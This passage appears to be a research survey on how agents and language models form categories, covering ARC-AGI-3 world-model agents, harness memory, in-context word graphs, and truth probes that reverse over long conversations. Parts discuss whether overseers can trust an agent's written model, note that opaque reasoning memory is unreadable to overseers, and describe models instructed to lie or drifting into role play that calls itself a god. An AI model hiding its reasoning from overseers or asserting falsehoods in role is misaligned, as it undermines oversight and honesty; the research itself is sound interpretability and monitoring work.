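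An invented game shows how this process can change an agent's object types. It has a corridor of seven cells. Cell 3 is green, cells 1 and 5 are grey, and cell 7 is yellow. The only actions are left and right.

The agent presses left twice. The green cell moves to cell 2 and then stops beside the grey one. The agent writes a model with a player (green), walls (grey) and an exit (yellow). It presses right twice, and the player moves to cell 4, as the model predicts. The planner finds no way to the exit, because the model treats the grey cell in cell 5 as a wall. The agent presses right anyway, to test the model. The player moves to cell 5 and pushes the grey cell to cell 6.

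| Version of the model | Object types | Rule for grey cells | Moves reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Player, wall, exit | They never move | 4 of 5 |
| Patched | Player, wall, crate, exit | The one that started in cell 5 moves when pushed, but the one in cell 1 doesn't | 5 of 5 |
| Simplified | Player, block, exit | They move when pushed if there is room behind them | 5 of 5 |

The patched and simplified models fit the recorded moves equally well, but the patched model is little help on the next level, where the grey cells start in new places and all look the same. The simplified model predicts what each of them will do. Like the original model, it has a single type for grey cells, but it also tracks each cell's position, so it can distinguish situations that the original could not. If the next push moves the block onto the yellow cell and wins the level, the agent also has to change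 the yellow cell's type from an exit for the player to a target for the block.

### Code compared with notes

A later study, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested which parts of this cycle matter. It compared four variants of a simpler agent on the 25 games that the foundation has made public:

- The notes variant had to keep a written description of its world model, but not a program.
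- The code variant also had to maintain a program and a planner.
- The simplification variant also received regular instructions to simplify the program. One told it to "compress the ontology and dynamics".
- The verification variant also received fixed templates, had to reproduce past pictures exactly and had programs to check that it did.

Each variant played every game once with each of two language models, at two levels of reasoning effort.

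| Average score (%) | Notes | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

A stronger language model or more reasoning raised every variant's score, often by more than any change in how the agent recorded its model. With GPT-5.5, notes scored higher than code at both levels of reasoning effort. Simplification lowered the score only in the weakest setting, perhaps because the agent had not yet found a stable model to simplify. Verification always scored highest, but sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as notes.

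The notes variant could still write and run short programs, so the study measured the value of maintaining a program, not of using code in general. The verification variant also had ready-made templates, which may account for some of its lead.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of the notes and verification variants with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The verification variant finished all 183 levels and scored about 99% at both extra-high and maximum effort. The notes variant left five levels unfinished at extra-high effort. At maximum effort it finished every level and scored 96%, taking 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification variant took 7,758 actions. These results replace those from May, when the original agent finished 15 of the 25 games with GPT-5.5 and scored 58.12%.

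Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the same games with Claude models and a similar system called Schema, although they replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Schema separates the problem of turning the coloured cells into objects, variables and relations from the problem of finding the rules for how these change. In effect, it has to choose an ontology before it can write a world model.

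GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the 25 games became public, so it may have seen material about them during training. An agent that recognizes a game can recall its categories instead of constructing them. Results on games that the foundation keeps unpublished are therefore better evidence that an agent builds its own categories.

### Remembering from one move to the next

Those results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a language model to a task. The harness passes each observation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. The model's weights don't change during a game, so it can use what it learned on earlier moves only if the harness passes that information back to it. If the harness drops the model's reasoning, the model may have to work out what the grey cells are again at every move.

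OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only a list of moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and to summarize long records instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With Codex, which also gave it files and a way to run code, the same model scored 96% in Rodionov's notes variant.

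ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter on a set of games outside the public 25 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes further results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

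| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Extra reasoning seems to make up for some of the missing memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at both levels, and the best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. We would expect this pattern if the model, without its earlier reasoning, had to rebuild part of its understanding at each move.

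The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role, however, because memory lets a model keep a good ontology only after the model has found one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol much the same kind of memory, and the model still scored only 38.3% on the public games, which the foundation considers easier.

People also disagree about which harnesses are fair. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This seems to exclude the agents built by Rodionov and Zeng and colleagues from the main rankings. A separate competition allows purpose-built systems, and the research group Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the group's June entry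 as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python, so agents of this type don't need one of the largest models.

### Categories from familiar games

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how agents go wrong when they form categories, which the scores don't show. ARC Prize examined 160 records of play by two earlier models, both of which had scored below 1%. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a general rule. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never combined these into the rule that it should point the container and then pour, to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

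The models also applied categories from games they knew. They described unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted moves on actions that made sense only in those games. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combinations of keys was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. An agent that sees a "paddle" in a few coloured cells will look for a ball and may ignore the cells that matter.

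An agent can even win a level with a wrong ontology. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match their shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. In the same game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that it could switch to, but never committed to that description.

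The old harness may explain some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after every action will struggle to commit to anything, and OpenAI concluded that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion came from the harness. But premature commitment also affects agents with a good memory. In one game, Rodionov's verification variant scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the notes and simplification variants scored 91% and 100%. Rodionov calls this "tunnel vision" and suggests that agents could keep several competing models, or choose actions that could disprove their current model. Exact replay does little to prevent the problem, because an agent can keep patching a bad model until it fits.

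### New models from old parts

The programs these agents write are good evidence for the construction view, because they group the cells of a new game into objects in a way no earlier program did, and we can read the grouping in the code. But the language model had already learned most of the features, such as pushing, rotating and matching shapes, and the agent combines them much as the Model Synthesis Architecture combined strength, effort and injury.

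Some systems may depend heavily on such familiar parts. The Decoder describes tests of Anthropic's Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, which looks much more like selecting an ontology than constructing one. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a high score on new games can come partly from a large stock of ready-made game concepts.

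We can't tell from ARC-AGI-3 whether an agent would keep its categories after a game. Rodionov's agents kept their files from level to level but started every game with a clean workspace, so the experimenter decided that the ontology would not carry over to the next game. Within a game, the agents had good reason to keep a category that worked, because later levels built on earlier ones.

In contrast, two robot planning systems from 2025, ExoPredicator and SkillWrapper, reuse the categories they invent across tasks. These categories are predicates, such as whether a cup is full or whether the robot is holding something. Pretrained models propose the predicates, and the systems learn from the robot's experience how its actions change them. ExoPredicator also models processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating up. Both systems use their predicates to plan tasks that were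 not part of the learning phase, but the predicates remain specific to one robot's skills and surroundings.

### Whether the agent acts on the model it writes

A program in an agent's files might not determine the agent's moves. Rodionov's original agent had instructions to use the plan executor, but it could also send actions directly to the game. In the later study, the instructions didn't mention the executor. The verification variant had instructions to plan with its program, but nothing enforced this, and the controlling software didn't check how the program contributed to each move.

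The success of the notes variant adds to the doubt, because the agent played almost as well without maintaining a program. Even when it maintains one, it may be playing from its own reasoning and writing the program mainly because the instructions require it. Its notes could be a by-product in the same way.

One could test this by secretly changing a rule in the program and seeing whether the agent's moves change. The rule would have to concern a situation that hasn't come up yet, or the replay check would reveal the change. In the corridor game, for example, a researcher could change what happens when one block hits another and see whether the agent starts to avoid such collisions. Rodionov's experiments did not include such a test. Requiring the agent to use the plan executor would also help, since the agent would have to stop whenever the game departed from the written model. But the agent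 could still choose its plan without using the model and then pass it through the executor.

Even so, a written model has advantages over activations for an overseer, who can read the list of object types and run the program on a situation that hasn't happened to see what it predicts. In Rodionov's verification variant, the agent may patch a picture it can't explain by hand, but the checking program then prints a warning, and the instructions tell the agent to treat each patch as a sign that the model lacks a rule, an object type or a hidden variable. The warnings therefore give the overseer a list of known gaps in the agent's ontology.

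The names in the program can mislead, though. An agent may call something a "wall" long after it has learned to push it. It may also win a level with a false theory, as Opus did. A successful replay shows only that the model fits the moves so far, and the patched and simplified models of the corridor both fit them. This check can be exact because the games are deterministic and small enough for a program to reproduce every cell. An overseer of an agent in a less orderly setting could not expect such an exact check.

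The notes that a model keeps under the standard harness are more likely to affect its play, because they carry much of what it has learned forward to the next move. An overseer may still have to translate them, since ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the games in compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. With the provider adapter, the model also carries forward a reasoning state that ARC Prize calls opaque, and it scored about 37 points higher than with the standard harness. This gives developers who want the best results a strong reason to choose a form of memory that overseers can't read.

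## Language models that take on new word meanings from the prompt

A language model can also pick up new relations between words without writing a program or notes. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words new neighbours to test whether such relations appear in a model's activations.

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The prompt was a random walk over the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to continue the walk with a valid neighbour, but nothing in the prompt mentioned a grid. Other versions used a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. They repeated the experiment with four other models, which had between 1 billion and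 9 billion weights.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages differed most. As the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens, the plot came to look like the grid. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits, but in a later layer they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the new arrangement put them.

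The model's accuracy, measured as the probability it gave to valid neighbours, rose slowly, then much faster beyond a certain prompt length. That length grew with the size of the graph. Park and colleagues compare this, loosely by their own account, to percolation, in which scattered links suddenly join into one large network. The analogy fits the grid less well than the ring, because the grid prompts came from a single walk, whose links are always joined to one another.

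### Energy as a measure of fit

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations matched the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. If h_i is the average activation for word i, the energy is

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where the sum covers every pair of linked words, each counted once. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations.

Suppose four words form a ring, from apple to bird to milk to sand and back to apple, and the model represents them as the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The squared distance is 1 between neighbouring corners and 2 between opposite corners.

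| Order around the square | Apple–bird | Bird–milk | Milk–sand | Sand–apple | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, bird, milk, sand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Apple, milk, bird, sand | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The order that matches the ring has the lower energy. But energy also falls when the words move closer together. Halving the sides of the square would cut the energy of the wrong order from 6 to 1.5, and if all four words were at the same point, the energy would be 0 and the model could no longer tell them apart. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how spread out the words are. One way is to divide by the total for all six pairs of words, which is 8 for this square. The right order then scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.75, whatever the size of the square. Park and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard spread and found similar but noisier results.

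In their experiments, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum, which was above zero, shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They suggest that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement of the words and then uses it to predict the next word.

There are at least three ways to interpret this. The model may have built a new ontology that defines "apple" by its place on the grid. It may have kept an old structure and temporarily attached new labels to it. Or the grid in the activations may be a by-product of a simpler process, such as copying pairs of words from earlier in the prompt.

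### Copying pairs of words

Andy Arditi argues for the copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so this prediction is always valid.

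The circuit has two kinds of attention head, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Previous-token heads give each word information about the word before it. Induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Arditi switched off different sets of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid | Grid visible in the activations |
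|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 85% | Not given |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | No |

The model could therefore represent the grid clearly in its activations and still do badly. Arditi suggests that this representation comes from the previous-token heads. Each time "apple" appears, they add a trace of the preceding word to its activation. That word is always a neighbour on the grid, so the average activation for "apple" over many appearances contains a little of each neighbour.

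In the four-word ring, this can produce the right structure from vectors that don't reflect it at all. If the words start as four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, every pair has a squared distance of 2, and the energy of the ring's four links is 8. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1 and leaves that between opposite words at 2. The vectors now form a unit square with the words in the right order, and the energy is 4. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and recovered the 4-by-4 grid in one step.

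The energy can therefore fall without any search for a better arrangement. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) prove a more general result for a simplified network. If its attention heads average over each word's neighbours, the activations become more graph-like as the prompt gets longer and from layer to layer. Their theory also explains why the energy doesn't fall all the way to zero. The theory takes the pattern of attention as given, but they report that their assumptions cover more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

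Park and colleagues had considered copying too. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model copied perfectly after a word had appeared once or twice, but Llama's accuracy followed a different curve. This rules out perfect copying but not slower copying, since a pair may have to appear many times before an induction circuit predicts it confidently.

### Whether the model uses the grid

A by-product may still be useful. Park and colleagues moved the activation for the current word to another word's position along the first two components. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change.

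Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the part of the activations that contained the grid. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Switching off the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 19% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the grid affects the model's predictions, although copying still appears to account for most of the accuracy. Ransome also found that the grid occupied almost unrelated directions in the activations when the same words were in different places, so a researcher who had located it for one prompt would have to locate it again for the next.

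Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of the same 16 words. When each type of walk made up half the prompt, both shapes could be recovered from the activations, in separate sets of directions. They argue that an induction circuit would have blended the two shapes, and conclude that copying and inference about the whole graph happen in parallel.

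In another test, the researchers took the activation at the end of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. This raised the model's predictions for grid neighbours, including some that had never followed that word in the ring prompt. The result is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the inserted activation came from a long walk on the grid that had almost certainly included those pairs. The copying heads could already have added those neighbours to the activation.

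An experiment in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations better. Each place on a hidden 4-by-4 grid had four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and the prompt showed one of them at random at each step. The prompt left out all transitions between certain pairs of words whose places were neighbours. The model, Gemma 2 27B, still favoured these transitions over invalid ones, which it could not have done by copying pairs from the prompt.

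The model had already learned to group the four animals together in training, though, so only the links between the groups were new. It could have learned that foods tend to follow animals without building a map of the whole grid.

### Rearranging the days of the week

Words that already have a strong order are a better test of whether a model relabels an old structure. Earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a shuffled order on a new ring and gave the model random pairs of days that were neighbours on it.

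The old ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the normal week at first but switched to the new order after enough examples. The model had therefore added a new structure without giving up the old one, and the old one did not determine the later answers even though it was more prominent.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated the new order of the days as a rule instead of giving examples. They looked for it at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, rather than at the word for the day. They scored each order by the rank correlation between distances in the activations and distances around the ring, where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma 4 31B, the new order scored 0.87 and the normal week scored −0.03. At the word for the day, the activations still followed the normal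 week, which may explain much of the difference from Park and colleagues' result.

Model size also mattered. Qwen 3.5 9B kept the old ring, and Llama 3.1 8B formed almost no trace of the new one. A Llama model of the same size had shown a clear grid after a long walk. This contrast fits the idea that the grid came from seeing linked words side by side many times, although the two studies measured activations at different places.

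To test for relabelling, David and Fomin told the models that the seven days formed a hierarchy, with some days the "parents" of others. The activations then grouped the days by their level in the hierarchy, and the ring disappeared. The ring would have remained if the models had only moved labels around it, so this is the clearest evidence against simple relabelling. It also counts against neighbour mixing as a complete explanation. In a similar hierarchy of unrelated nouns, parents and their children were the pairs farthest apart, whereas mixing should have brought them together.

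To test for an effect on behaviour, David and Fomin then replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another and asked which day came next. Gemma 4 31B always named the day after the substituted one, following the new order under the new rule and the usual order in a prompt with the normal week.

David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer from a map that the context has set up. But the prompt listed the days in order, so the model could also have found the substituted day in the list and copied the next item. Its trouble with longer questions fits this explanation. It always answered one-step questions correctly, but its accuracy over questions of various lengths was 57% when it had to answer immediately and 100% when it worked through the list one step at a time. With a complete map, counting three days ahead should not have been so much harder than counting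 one. David and Fomin accept that their test doesn't show which geometric feature of the activations carries the order, and they leave open whether the model builds a new structure for the days or reconfigures the old one.

### Maps that go unused

An ontology should be useful for more than one kind of question. Someone who has learned a building's layout by walking around it can also say which room is two doors down from the kitchen. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can likewise use the graphs they pick up from a prompt. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 27 billion weights, and arranged the words on grids or in lines.

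In the simpler test, the models only had to continue the walk. They usually gave a valid neighbour when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the next word followed directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although only a few formatting tokens then separated the walk from the answer. The activations during the walk matched the graph equally well in both cases.

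In the harder test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the prompt followed the walk with several pairs of words that shared a rule. For example, the second word in each pair, such as "city" and "wing", was always two places below the first on the grid. The model then had to complete a new pair. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open-weight models reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps.

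This is hardly better than guessing. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the words that had appeared next to the given word would score 33%. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one. The prompt showed six of these pairs. A model that ignored the grid could rule out the 12 words in those examples and the word in the question, guess among the remaining three, and also be right a third of the time.

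The models could work out the rule when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some scored more than 75%. Lepori and colleagues also found that the activations for the words matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, even though applying the rule required the layout. Longer walks didn't help. They call such representations "inert", meaning that researchers can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

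The reasoning models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, did better. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can describe a layout in words instead of relying only on activations. Several did well when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when given the coordinates, so they too had trouble with the layout rather than the rule. Telling the models the grid's size helped, but they still fell short of a perfect score. All four models date from 2025. Their successors, which can work out nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games when they keep their earlier reasoning, would probably do much better.

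These results make it hard to call the grid in the smaller open-weight models a new ontology. Ransome's experiment shows that the grid helps a model continue a walk, but the model can't do much else with it. The grid is more like a habit of expecting certain words after others than a description of where things are.

### Different mechanisms for different tasks

A model also needs some record of its task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for this record in the activations produced by prompts with several worked examples, such as words followed by their antonyms. They took the activation from the colon just before an answer and inserted it into a prompt with no examples. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, Gemma 3 models could then perform the task on a new word with a substantial part of the accuracy they had with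 examples. The other two tasks required counting.

Activations from other punctuation and formatting tokens mostly had no such effect, yet a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from almost any of these tokens. The model carried task information throughout the prompt but produced a usable instruction only when it was about to answer.

Some of these instructions also covered only a short stretch of text. When the model had to perform three different tasks in a row, the activation at the colon usually covered only the first. Instructions for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. Li and colleagues note that they copied one token's activation at one layer, so they could have missed instructions spread over several tokens or layers. Even so, their results give reason not to assume that a model holds one steady description of its task throughout a prompt.

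The shape of the activations also depends on the kind of task. Hosseini and colleagues treated the activations for successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned. In ordinary prose and in walks on a grid, the path became straighter as the model read more context. On the grid, it was straightest when the model best distinguished neighbours from other words.

In question-and-answer prompts, such as countries followed by their capitals, the path became straighter only in the repeated formatting between question and answer. Its straightness didn't change consistently in the answers, even when they were correct. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a language model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of task.

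Their evidence for the toolkit is indirect. A measure that tracks learning in one task but not another may miss something the tasks share. They also studied only one family of models and didn't alter the activations to test the effect. But the idea fits the other experiments well, because the competing explanations could each be right for a different task or model. Copying accounts for most of what an 8-billion-parameter model does on a random walk, while a larger model that reads a stated hierarchy seems to do something that neither copying nor relabelling explains.

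Researchers may find different meanings depending on where in a prompt they look. Someone who examined Gemma only at the word "Monday" would find the ordinary order of the week and miss the new order that Gemma represents by the end of the same sentence. Directions that separate true statements from false ones can also shift during a conversation.

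## Concept directions that change during a conversation

To read a concept such as truth from a model's activations, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that should be high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe has one weight for each activation, so the weights define a direction in the space of activations, called a concept direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is running to push the output towards the concept or away from it, which is called steering.

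A real model computes thousands of activations for each token, but two are enough to show how a probe can go wrong. The numbers in this table are invented. A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply.

| Illustrative activations (x, y) | Turn 1 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| False answer | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Score of the true answer, 2x + y | 5 | −3 |
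| Score of the false answer, 2x + y | −5 | 3 |
| Margin (true score minus false score) | 10 | −6 |

A simple way to fit the probe is to subtract the false answer's activations from the true answer's. At turn 1 this gives the direction (4, 2), which can be halved to give the score 2x + y. At turn 10 the same score has the wrong sign for both answers. Steering with the turn 1 direction also fails at turn 10. Adding (4, 2) to the false answer's activations turns them into the true answer's at turn 1, but at turn 10 it moves them from (2, −1) to (6, 1), which is farther from the true answer's.

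The activations at turn 10 still separate true from false, because y is 1 for the true answer and −1 for the false one at both turns. A researcher who averaged over the two turns would have found the y direction, although its margin is only 2.

### Replaying a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then fitted a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

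The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After two examples, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The probe might have detected only which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers fitted a new one to questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

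They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin had gone from positive to negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's own answers changed in much the same way.

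| Gemma's answers that were correct | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not given | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, a denial of experience counts as correct, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal on them was at least as clear.

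A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the model criticized its earlier answers, the margin recovered substantially but not completely. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

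For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, fitted to the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering Gemma along this direction made it more likely to answer "yes". The same steering still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. An intervention that works in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another.

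### True within the conversation

Another possible explanation is that the direction stands for "true within this conversation". Its meaning would then stay the same while the statements it applies to change, just as "yesterday" keeps its meaning but refers to a different day each time the date changes. A model with one fixed ontology and a variable for the context would show the same reversal. In the invented example, x could track what counts as true in the conversation, and y what is true in the world.

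The reversal is also weak evidence of a new ontology because the model still sorts answers into the same two groups and only changes which group some of them go in. Similarly, the mover who finds a piano unexpectedly heavy corrects a prediction without needing a new category.

Several results fit this reading. A conversation about chakras has no bearing on whether sound travels through a vacuum, so general facts should keep their scores. The quick swings during the argument also make sense if the direction follows the side the model is currently playing. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role play over a lasting change of belief as the explanation.

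Training may produce such a direction because the direction helps the model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helped the network predict what came next, and it developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones.

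The stories that Lampinen and colleagues tested are harder to explain on this reading. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, its scores for questions about the story hardly changed, although the civilization was real within the story. The reading could still hold if the direction tracks only what the model asserts in its own role. The steering result also fits the reading poorly, since a push towards "true within this conversation" should favour "yes" everywhere. But that experiment used a different direction at a different token, so it is only weak evidence against the reading.

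*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of context more directly, by placing premises before a statement and measuring how a probe's estimate of its truth changed. One probe for Llama 2 7B, fitted to statements without premises, gave an average probability of 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones, roughly as expected if it tracked whether a statement is true given what came before. But replacing the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters changed the estimate about as much as the real premises did. Fitting the probe to statements with premises reduced the effect of this irrelevant text to a little over half that of the real premises. The direction therefore seems to respond to context in general as well as to what the context implies.

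Another test is to look for a stage at which the model represents the plain fact before adjusting it to the context. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) fitted one truth direction for Llama 3.1 8B under instructions to be honest and another under instructions to lie. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matching directions and −1 for opposite ones (it is −0.6 for the directions at turns 1 and 10 in the invented example). The two directions were nearly parallel in earlier layers, then rotated until they were almost opposite. The direction for left and right also rotated when the model had to describe a scene from another person's point of view. These results support the idea that the model starts from a shared fact and transforms it to suit the task.

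However, the result may not extend to long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal already present in the first of Gemma's layers where they could reliably read factuality. An instruction to lie may leave a model's record of the facts intact while a long role play alters it, although the different results could also come from differences in the models or methods.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests another possibility, that a truth probe may follow the answer a model settles on more than the truth. Tran fitted a probe to a model's first answers to trivia questions and then had a user argue for a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the chance that the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one fell from 85% to 65%. The probe's score also tended to rise when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked again. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern on new questions, but four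 other models did not.

A context variable therefore explains much of the reversal, but researchers have not established what that variable is. It could represent whether a statement is true within the conversation, whether the model would assert it in its current role, or whether it matches the answer the model is keeping. These often agree, and a probe fitted only on cases where they agree could be tracking any of them.

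### Whether there is one list of concepts

A probe looks for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce the list of concepts from the model itself. Given a list of activations a, a sparse autoencoder computes the strengths f of many candidate features and then uses them to rebuild the activations:

f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers set by training, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the loss

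‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

where the first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations, S(f) penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The full set of features is called a dictionary, and its size is the researcher's choice.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain a canonical list of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be broken into smaller parts. They give an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for every combination, so it needs only one to describe the same square. If the penalty is 0.1 for each active feature, the larger dictionary cuts the total penalty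 from 0.2 to 0.1 without adding any information.

The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature improves the rebuilt activations, the smaller dictionary was missing information. If it makes them worse, it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had, and the researchers replace the similar features there with it. They used this method on dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, sorting the features by how closely their directions matched, and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

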